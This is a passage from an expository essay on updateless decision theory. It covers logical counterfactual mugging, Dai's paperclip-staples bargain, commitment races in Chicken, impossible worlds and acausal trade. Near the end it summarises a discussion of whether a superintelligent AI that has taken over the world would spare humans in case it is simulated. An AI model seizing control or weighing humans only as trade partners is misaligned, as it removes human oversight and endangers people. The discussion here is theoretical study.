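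For Dai's bargain, this rule allows both maximizers to use 1 + 1 = 2 and the first digit of pi, because neither changes when they imagine a different millionth digit. If a deal depends on 1 + 1 itself, the imagined case has a different sum, so the rule would have the agent set aside 1 + 1 = 2, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should accept the deal.

### Soto's objections

Soto argued in 2024 that no decision theory can have the full benefits of both learning and updateless choice. His example is the trillionth digit of pi. An agent may want to keep its choices independent of this digit in case it meets Omega, but the digit could also be useful. If the only other use were to answer a television quiz question, the agent could decide in advance to calculate the digit for the quiz and ignore it everywhere else. Usually, though, an agent can't foresee what a piece of mathematics will be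 useful for.

If the agent learned everything before deciding which facts to use, that decision would depend on what it had learned, including the facts it was meant to leave out. If the decision did not depend on those facts, the agent would be choosing from the viewpoint it had before learning them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never be afraid of information. Soto agreed, but worried that an updateless agent's past self has to decide which later actions will depend on which facts, and may decide badly because it knows so little. An agent that commits permanently after three seconds of thought will keep whatever mistaken beliefs it had at that moment.

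These early commitments can also conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* uses payoffs of 0 for a driver who dares while the other swerves, −1 for one who swerves while the other dares, and −10 for a crash. Suppose each driver thinks the other is 95% likely to swerve when faced with a firm commitment to dare. Committing then has an expected value of −0.5, which is better than the −1 from giving way. But if both commit, they crash and each gets −10.

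More thought might prevent the crash, but each driver has an incentive to commit before considering the other's plans. A driver who works out that the other is going to dare does best to swerve, and a rival who can predict this will dare. According to Soto, updateless agents can fall into this race to commit first because they do what looks best from their early beliefs, so making agents updateless does not by itself ensure that they cooperate.

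This bears on Dai's bargain because both maximizers must judge it from viewpoints where the digit is still unknown. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs would end up equally updateless and trade from roughly the same state of ignorance. But he did not think disaster was inevitable, because agents might learn that some kinds of thinking are usually safe, and agents that commit too rashly might not survive long.

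### Revising what one should have believed

*Open-minded updatelessness* is meant to reduce the harm from early commitments when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. A closed-minded agent keeps its original policy, while an open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, then adopts the policy that looks best from that revised starting point.

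In the example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy. If she would dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. She commits to daring, but he dares anyway, and she realises for the first time that some drivers dare regardless. If she decides she should have given such drivers a probability of 1/2, her old policy has an expected value of −5 and swerving has an expected value of −1, so she swerves. The two policies are equally good when the probability is 1/10.

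Open-minded Alice judges policies from a revised prior instead of simply updating on what she has seen. An updateful Alice would conclude that this driver dares whatever her policy is, since a predictor who foresaw her policy would have swerved, and she would swerve however rare such drivers were. If open-minded Alice thinks she should have given such drivers a probability of only 5%, she still dares, because a policy of daring is worth −0.5 under the revised prior.

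An opponent can exploit her open-mindedness. An ordinary predictor may choose to dare solely to make her think of reckless drivers. If her revised probability is above 1/10, she swerves and gets −1 when she could have had 0. No method can always be both immune to this trick and optimal from the revised starting point. The post argues for optimality. A commenter objected that an agent who can revoke a commitment gives up value. The reply was that she gives up nothing in expectation, by the probabilities she now thinks she should have had.

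The paperclip maximizer had already considered both parities of the millionth digit, so learning the digit is not a discovery of this kind, and an open-minded maximizer would still hand over its universe. But one of the idea's originators explained that an agent may also revise its starting beliefs by reflecting on how anyone should assign them. The agent could then decide that it should never have given any weight to 1 + 1 = 3. To keep its deal over the millionth digit, it needs a reason why the same reflection does not remove the weight it gave to an even digit.

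### Week after week with the same digit

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski tests how long an agent should keep ignoring what it has learned. Omega makes the same offer every week, based on the same digit of pi. If the digit had been different, Omega would have brought $10,000 each time. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 for a million dollars in an impossible world. If an extra dollar is worth the same however much money the agent has, the hundredth offer is as good as the first, judged by what the agent knew at the start, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to lose their enthusiasm well before the hundredth week.

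Demski describes a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the starting viewpoint moves forward in time but stays behind the agent's current knowledge. For example, in week t an agent might use its beliefs from week t/10. If it calculated the digit in week 10, it would pay through week 99, losing $9,900, and then stop. In Dai's bargain, such an agent would hand over the universe if it had to choose soon after the calculation, but not if it had to choose much later. Demski uses the condition to show that, without it, an updateless agent may never learn what problem it is facing. He does not insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

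Demski imagines a critic who objects that an updateless agent departs from what looks best locally only when it has a good reason, and that any updating gives the agent an incentive to rewrite itself. He answers that a reason based on the agent's starting beliefs is not necessarily a good one, and that an agent with broad starting beliefs might rewrite itself to escape the nonsense in them. He also knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their way of deciding, but the tiling results that he and colleagues have since sketched weaken that part of his answer.

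Another of his proposals treats the possibilities as parties to a bargain, so that none can make unlimited demands. Suppose Omega will come five times and the player has $500. The player chooses how many times to pay to maximise the product of what it ends up with in the two cases.

| Payments | Wealth if the player gains | Wealth if the player pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
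| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The player pays twice. The calculation assumes both sides would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each would instead keep its $500, the side that pays could only lose, so there would be no bargain. Demski acknowledges this difficulty and suggests the payments might be part of a larger deal.

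To extend the idea to Dai's bargain, suppose both maximizers hand over the same fraction a of any universe they control. The paperclip maximizer ends up with (1 − a) × 10^10 paperclips if the digit is odd and a × 10^20 if it is even. If it maximizes the product of these amounts, each raised to the power of its probability, the best a equals the probability of an even digit. At even odds, it gives up half its universe. For a partner who depends on a falsehood that had one chance in a billion of being true, it gives up a billionth. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips gives up everything in both cases. The agent that maximizes the product can therefore start from a very early viewpoint without much risk, but the two parties may disagree about a, since a staples maximizer using the same odds would prefer 1 − a.

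### Which prior to start from

Demski also asks what starting beliefs we would give an AI if we already knew what humans value. His critic says we should give it exactly our own, because broader beliefs would sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in, and narrower ones would miss deals we would endorse. But we can't write our own beliefs down. If we had narrowed them to two candidates and the AI could work out which was right, the critic agrees that it should use the right one, whereas an AI that stayed updateless between the two might bring about a catastrophe. Demski concludes that people, too, are still finding out which starting beliefs they should use, so they should revise them as they learn.

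A commenter would have agents set aside much less knowledge, remaining updateless about physics but learning about logic from experience. Such an agent pays when a coin lands tails but refuses both bargains over pi. The commenter expected this position to imply something like Eventual Learning but had not proved it. Soto had objected to a similar proposal, arguing that the boundary between mathematical and physical knowledge may not be sharp and that other agents might still see an advantage in committing themselves before doing the mathematics.

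Demski considers a coin fair if he can naturally see the toss as part of a sequence in which heads come up about half the time and he can't find any other pattern to exploit. The digits of pi form such a sequence for someone who can't calculate them, but 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't naturally belong to one. However, the first digit of pi fails the test for anyone who knows how pi begins, and the millionth fails it for anyone with a suitable computer, so the test leaves open how much calculating power the agent should assume.

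## Whether anyone is on the other side of the deal

In Dai's story, the staples maximizer exists and argues with the paperclip maximizer in person. But if the digit is odd, there is no staples maximizer with a universe to give away. Similarly, if the digit in the mugging is even, there is no Omega with $10,000 to hand over. An agent that honours either deal after calculating the digit seems to be giving something up for a trading partner that doesn't exist.

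Defenders of these deals have understood the missing party in three ways. It may live in a logically impossible world that the agent has reason to care about anyway. It may be a calculation that the predictor really carries out. Or it may be a real agent somewhere else, playing the same game with a different digit and with the roles reversed.

### Caring about an impossible world

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev suggested that the builder of an updateless agent should give it a logical prior that records the builder's "logical degrees of caring". He likewise thought of an ordinary prior as a record of how much the builder cares about different kinds of physics, and he called both priors arbitrary. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* credits the post with the essential idea behind the algorithm from the 2013 MIRI workshop.

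An updateless agent multiplies its payoff in each world by that world's weight, so doubling a world's weight has the same effect as doubling everything the agent could gain or lose there. Suppose one player gives an odd digit a probability of one half, while another is certain the digit is even but cares equally about both worlds. Both value the policy of paying at $4,950. A calculation changes the second player's beliefs but need not change what that player cares about, so the player can still pay afterwards.

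Dai's paperclip maximizer would hand over its universe for the same reason if it cared about the paperclips in the even world. Whether it cares about them depends on how its builder defined its goal. A maximizer that counts only paperclips that exist would keep the universe, without making a mistake. Slepnev's suggestion therefore describes agents that would honour the deal, but it doesn't give other agents a reason to do so.

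A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* asked how an agent that did care about logically impossible worlds would act. That agent's prior gives the even world some weight, so for the agent that world is not impossible in the relevant sense. The agent can give up control if it expects the staples maximizer there to reciprocate. The commenter said this line of thought felt silly and wrong, and hoped someone would find a more sensible interpretation.

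In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev called this collection of worlds "Tegmark level 5", after the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark sorts hypothetical multiverses into four levels, the fourth of which contains every mathematical structure. Slepnev associated level 4 with an agent's weights on possible universe programs, and level 5 with its weights on logically inconsistent theories. He wasn't sure that the right decision theory would work this way, and thought a single kind of uncertainty might cover both.

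A commenter on Dai's post had already spoken of a fifth level in 2012, though less literally, as a heuristic that people might find useful. The commenter also noticed that they intuitively valued paperclips in proportion to their number when thinking about branches of a quantum universe, but on a logarithmic scale when thinking about logical uncertainty. They couldn't justify the difference. On a logarithmic scale, as calculated earlier, Dai's swap is attractive only when the probability of an even digit is between about one third and two thirds, so someone with these intuitions would trade with very few impossible worlds.

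In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov objected that the proposal contained a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. Nesov argued that statements are part of an agent's map of the world, and that what the agent can care about is the structures they refer to. Someone who cares about physics could also care about other abstract structures, but not about the sentences that describe them. Nesov allowed that there might be a prior over abstract structures, perhaps expressed through statements about them.

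His objection is damaging because, in standard logic, a consistent theory describes at least one structure and an inconsistent theory describes none. Arithmetic with the added axiom that the 10,000th digit of pi is 7 is inconsistent, so no structure fits it. A prior over structures would therefore give an odd digit no weight, and level 5 would contain theories but no worlds. Nolan's impossible worlds avoid this result because they need not be structures in the logician's sense. But Slepnev's agent then needs an account of what it means for such a world to contain 10^20 paperclips, and of why those paperclips should matter to the agent.

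A more modest defence appeared in another LessWrong discussion of the mugging. An agent can plan for a situation that turns out to be impossible, and others can respond to the plan. If the digit is odd, a plan to pay at an even digit earns $10,000. So before the digit is known, the player has a good reason to plan on paying, even without caring about the impossible case for its own sake. But the defence gives no reason to pay once the player has found that the digit is even, since paying then earns nothing in any world that exists.

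### Four agents, two of them impossible

One commenter added an impossible winner and loser to the two agents in Dai's bargain, which gave the inhabitants of the impossible world a say in the decision. In the commenter's description, the added pair have the bizarre property of knowing that they are impossible while still being able to reason.

A comparable case is the theory that adds to Peano arithmetic (PA) the claim that PA is inconsistent. Adding this claim creates no contradiction, so a mathematician can derive theorems from the new theory indefinitely without reaching the contradiction that PA is claimed to contain.

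The analogy fails for Dai's digit because arithmetic with an even millionth digit is inconsistent, and anyone who reasons from it can reach the contradiction by calculating the digit. Agents who never calculated the digit could avoid the contradiction, but both of Dai's maximizers can calculate it easily. The commenter specified that the analogy concerned what an agent can prove, not what is provable, but did not develop the distinction.

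It is also unclear what the impossible pair believe. If they know they are impossible, they must know that the digit is odd. All four agents then know this and can use it in their joint decision, and the paperclip maximizer keeps everything. The swap goes through only if the impossible pair find that the digit is even, in which case they think they are real and the other pair is impossible. One participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post agreed that each world looks just as impossible from the other.

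In the mugging, the same arrangement needs only two players because Omega's terms are fixed. The player in the world where the digit is even pays, and the player in the world where it is odd gets the reward. Here, too, each must think its own calculation is correct.

The paperclip maximizer has a proof that the digit is odd, and its impossible counterpart would be just as confident of a proof that the digit is even. Only one of the proofs is valid. This symmetry gives the maximizer a reason to doubt its own proof only if something could really make an agent believe an invalid one, and a predictor that edits programs could do that.

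### The altered copy

In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai suggested that a player should pay because it may be a copy that Omega has altered. His updateless decision theory had assumed that an agent is certain of its own source code. He thought he could relax this assumption, but he had not worked out the details.

Nesov replied that he no longer wanted to separate uncertainty about mathematics from uncertainty about the output of one's own program. Knowing a formal system is much like having a program one can run, and one can have the whole program without knowing what it will do. He concluded that the player is unsure of its program's behaviour, not of the program itself. This is true of a player that has yet to calculate the digit, but not of a player in an altered copy, whose program differs from the original.

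If Omega runs altered copies, the partner in the mugging is real. A copy sees an even digit when the actual digit is odd, and if the copy pays, Omega gives the original player $10,000. A player that cares about the original's money should pay if it thinks its chance of being the copy is more than 1/101.

Omega's request for money removes ordinary doubt about a calculation, but the player can still doubt whether they are the original, since a copy would seem to receive the same request.

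Whether anyone is on the other side of the deal depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega proves a theorem about the player, or relies on long experience with similar players, there is no copy of the player that the player might turn out to be.

### Recognising the false case from inside

The 2018 post with the two-bit clue example argues that even a predictor that edits programs may be unable to create the false case. Its agent uses the limit of a universal inductor, a logical inductor that is given no theorems. After seeing enough early binary digits of pi, the agent is nearly certain of the distant ones. Omega gives it $2 if a particular distant digit is 1, but only if the agent would pay $1 if that digit were 0.

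Let ε be the small probability that the agent assigns to the wrong value of the digit. If the digit is 1, the agent expects a policy of paying to earn 2(1 − ε) − ε, or 2 − 3ε dollars, so it adopts the policy. If the digit is 0, the agent expects the same policy to earn 2ε − (1 − ε), or 3ε − 1 dollars, so it refuses.

| Real digit | Agent that always pays | Agent using the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
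| 1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| 0 | −$1 | $0 |
| Average at even odds | $0.50 | $1 |

The agent promises to pay only when it is nearly sure it will never have to. If it finds a 0 where everything else it knows points to a 1, it can conclude that it is in Omega's imagined case and pay. Paying there earns it the real reward.

A commenter objected that no inductor can predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and that the mugging was designed for questions the agent cannot settle in advance. This objection is fair for an agent that must choose its policy early. But the agents in Slepnev's and Dai's problems calculate the digit before they act, and the dispute is about what they should do once they know it.

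The post argues that Omega can't cleanly change a universal inductor's calculations so that they also give 0 in the false case, because the inductor's traders include every efficient way of calculating the digit. Some use well-known formulas, and others use methods nobody has invented yet. Some calculate in encrypted form, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some constantly check themselves and report an error if anyone has altered a bit. One group of traders can also encode the digits in the price of an obscure sentence for another trader to read.

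To maintain the falsehood, Omega would have to falsify whatever these methods rely on, then whatever that relies on, until it had changed all of mathematics. The post gives the analogy of a program that uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising matrices, to choose its policy. The question of what this program would do if matrices had no such decomposition has no sensible answer.

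Omega could instead alter only the calculations that it recognises. Suppose the real digit is 1, and Omega does this to two inductors. In inductor A, most of the wealth belongs to traders whose methods Omega fails to recognise. A still assigns a high probability to the digit being 1, so it adopts the policy of paying, and Omega rewards it. In inductor B, most of the wealth belongs to traders that Omega can alter. B now assigns a high probability to the digit being 0, so it refuses to pay, and Omega gives it nothing. Yet A and B may give the same probabilities and make the same choices whenever nobody tampers with them.

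The post calls this an unfair problem because Omega rewards how an agent thinks instead of what it does. The ordinary mugging does not have this defect. Omega rewards a disposition, but two players who would respond identically to tails get the same reward, however they decide.

An agent that knew the digit and Omega's method could try to rewrite itself to pay only when its probabilities showed signs of tampering. This would work if Omega then simulated the rewritten agent. But Omega might reason that if the digit were 0, the agent would have discovered this before the game and rewritten itself to refuse. The agent would then get nothing.

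The post concludes that these problems are more about controlling the predictor's computation than about caring about impossible worlds. Sometimes the agent cannot control it. If someone simulates you believing that the moon is about to hit the Earth, and makes decisions based on the result, you probably can't do much about what the simulation does.

This argument is strongest against universal inductors, which contain every efficient method of calculation. Omega can deceive a small program that calculates the digit in one place, like the one Nesov used to explain his edit, by altering the calculation there. Such a program still has a reason to pay, since it might be an altered copy.

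### When nobody makes a copy

Another comment on the post describes a mugging that involves no tampering. Suppose nobody can yet learn anything about whether a certain digit is odd or even, but everyone will be able to calculate it later. Omega now estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 later, given that the digit is odd. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega then gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1.

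If Omega's estimate is accurate, an agent that is sure to pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and one that is sure to refuse has an expected gain of zero. Paying is therefore the better policy. Omega can use an ordinary conditional probability because it makes the estimate while it still considers both parities possible.

Once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd, however, it can't justify paying by saying that it might be a copy, because Omega never makes one. Omega has already made its estimate, and the $10 depends on the digit being even. Wanting to influence Omega's computation explains why an agent would want to be the kind of agent that pays, but not why it should still pay at this point, unless it is bound by its earlier policy or cares about the even world.

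Dai's bargain is closer to this game than to one with altered copies, because the two maximizers can rely only on each other's predictions. If the digit is odd, the staples maximizer's prediction makes no difference, because that maximizer controls nothing.

A copy could matter only if the digit were really even. The staples maximizer would then control a universe, and it might run an altered paperclip maximizer that wrongly found the digit to be odd and believed itself to be in control. If the copy handed over its imaginary universe, the staples maximizer would hand over the real one. A paperclip maximizer that gave even a one-in-a-billion probability to being this copy would do better to hand over control. But Dai mentions no copies in his story, and agents that predict each other by general reasoning don't need to make them.

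In another LessWrong discussion, one participant described the partner in acausal trade in a way that doesn't require a simulation. In this account, the parties to the trade are programs considered as mathematical objects, and the agents in each world only carry out the decisions. The two agents don't need to reason about every detail of each other, because they can both commit to following a much simpler procedure that contains only what they know in common.

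In Dai's bargain, then, the staples maximizer's program is the same mathematical object whatever the digit is. The paperclip maximizer may be able to work out that the program would agree to the swap. But a program can make paperclips only through an agent that controls a universe, and if the digit is odd, no agent running that program controls one. The paperclip maximizer would then have a trading partner that can't make any paperclips in return.

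### A real partner with another digit

A late commenter on Slepnev's post thought that the paperclip maximizer should hand over its universe for reasons unrelated to logical uncertainty. Similar games presumably take place in a vast number of universes, with the roles reversed in almost exactly half of them. If the maximizers all reason alike, a paperclip maximizer that gives up its universe can expect staples maximizers elsewhere to give up theirs.

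Suppose there are 1,000 such universes and each type of maximizer controls 500. If they all keep what they have, the total will be 500 × 10^10, or 5 × 10^12, paperclips. If they all swap, it will be 500 × 10^20, or 5 × 10^22. These paperclips are in real universes, so the paperclip maximizer can still want the swap even if it knows every digit of pi.

But the roles must actually be reversed somewhere. The millionth digit of pi is the same in every universe, so if every Omega used that digit and Dai's rule, the same maximizer would always be in control. Either the games have to use different digits, or some of them have to assign odd digits to the staples maximizer. A few reversed games are enough. If there is one for every billion games like the paperclip maximizer's own, it loses 10^10 paperclips in each of a billion universes, or 10^19 in total, and gains 10^20 in the reversed game.

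The trade then doesn't need the digit of pi. As the commenter noted, Omega could fly to a planet, find two maximizers with unrelated goals, and let one of them choose between a small gain for itself and a large one for the other. Whether to accept the trade depends on how many similar agents exist and how closely their choices are connected, as in Treutlein's model of cooperation across a large universe.

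The commenter also pointed out that the argument works only because paperclips have nothing to do with the millionth digit, and asked what would happen if the agent wanted pieces of paper saying that the digit is odd. The agents' goals would then refer to the digit, so one could no longer assume that games with the roles reversed are as common as games like the original.

The mugging is harder to describe as a trade with real partners. In his original post on the logical version, Nesov suggested treating the digit's position as a random variable. A player who pays at the 10,000th digit, which is even, would then be coordinating with players at positions where the digit is odd, such as the 10,001st. But those players get the $10,000, so the one who pays gains nothing unless it cares about their winnings as it does about its own. A maximizer that wants paperclips wherever they are doesn't have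 this problem.

Participants discussing Dai's bargain had already argued about whether an agent may take other games into account. One said that since about half of all logical coins come up heads, an agent with a reasonable prior over Omegas should always pay, but admitted that using such a prior was cheating. The reply was that the agent would then be coordinating with players in other games as well as with its own counterfactual opponent, which breaks the rules of the thought experiment. An agent that keeps the whole universe does well at the problem as stated, because it gets all of whichever universe it is offered, but dividing all the possible universes at once is a different problem.

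The first participant replied that the statement about half of all logical coins seemed to capture the intended kind of problem. But they agreed that cooperation is right only to the extent that one cannot isolate the thought experiment from other instances of it, and that anyone who believes this should restate the problem with an explicit scope. The latecomer to Slepnev's discussion also agreed, but was confused about what to do if the game really was isolated.

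The reply is correct about the problem Dai posed, and it also provides a way to test intuitions about the swap. A person who favours the swap can imagine that Omega made only one universe and that no similar game takes place anywhere else. If the swap no longer appeals to them, they were probably thinking of a trade with real partners.

### Guessing what an impossible partner wants

A further, practical objection came up in a LessWrong discussion of whether a superintelligent AI that had taken over the world might spare humans in case it was in a simulation. One participant proposed that the AI should also consider simulations in which its logical conclusions about who wins such struggles were false. It would then have a reason to be kind to all weaker agents, since it could never be certain that they had nothing to trade. A critic replied that it would be very hard to know how to keep such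 a deal, and said they had no idea how to please whoever held power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

The proposer thought the AI could avoid choosing among possible partners, because there are enough stars to leave room for all the weaker agents. The critic answered that this was true only if "agent" kept its usual meaning. The beings might care about rocks, or about agents that do not exist yet, and then there would not be enough room for everyone.

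The usual ways of guessing at unfamiliar values, such as expecting simple goals to be more common than complicated ones, may also fail. The critic pointed out that mathematics would work differently in the impossible world, so longer descriptions might get more weight than shorter ones and the weights could still add up to 1. The proposer argued that evolution makes creatures that love torture rare, but the critic answered that the inhabitants of such a world need not have evolved. The proposer also granted that there are some false statements nobody can imagine being true. Any method of working out what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5 probably relies on 2 + 2 being 4 at some point.

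The critic would have AIs start with partners whose values are easier to guess, such as the winners in branches of history that split off recently, and expand the coalition from there. Deals across logical possibilities would come last. The critic thought they would be worth trying eventually, but saw a decent chance that they basically wouldn't work.

Both thought experiments avoid this difficulty by stipulation. Omega states its terms, and the staples maximizer wants staples. Those goals would plausibly stay the same if the millionth digit of pi were different. This is much less clear for Dai's deal over 1 + 1 = 2, since even counting staples requires addition. The commenter on Dai's post who asked how an agent that cared about impossible worlds would act also suggested that some of these worlds might have no stable mathematical truths. An agent could not then compare payoffs across them,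 and the commenter could think of no sensible way for it to act.

Uncertainty about the partner's values also raises how likely the partner's world must be for a deal to be worthwhile. Suppose the paperclip maximizer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly what the partner wants, and the partner reciprocates only if the guess is right. The odds on the partner's world would then have to exceed 10^−7 instead of 10^−10. Nobody has suggested how to estimate the odds on a world where 2 + 2 = 5, or the chance of guessing correctly what a partner there wants.
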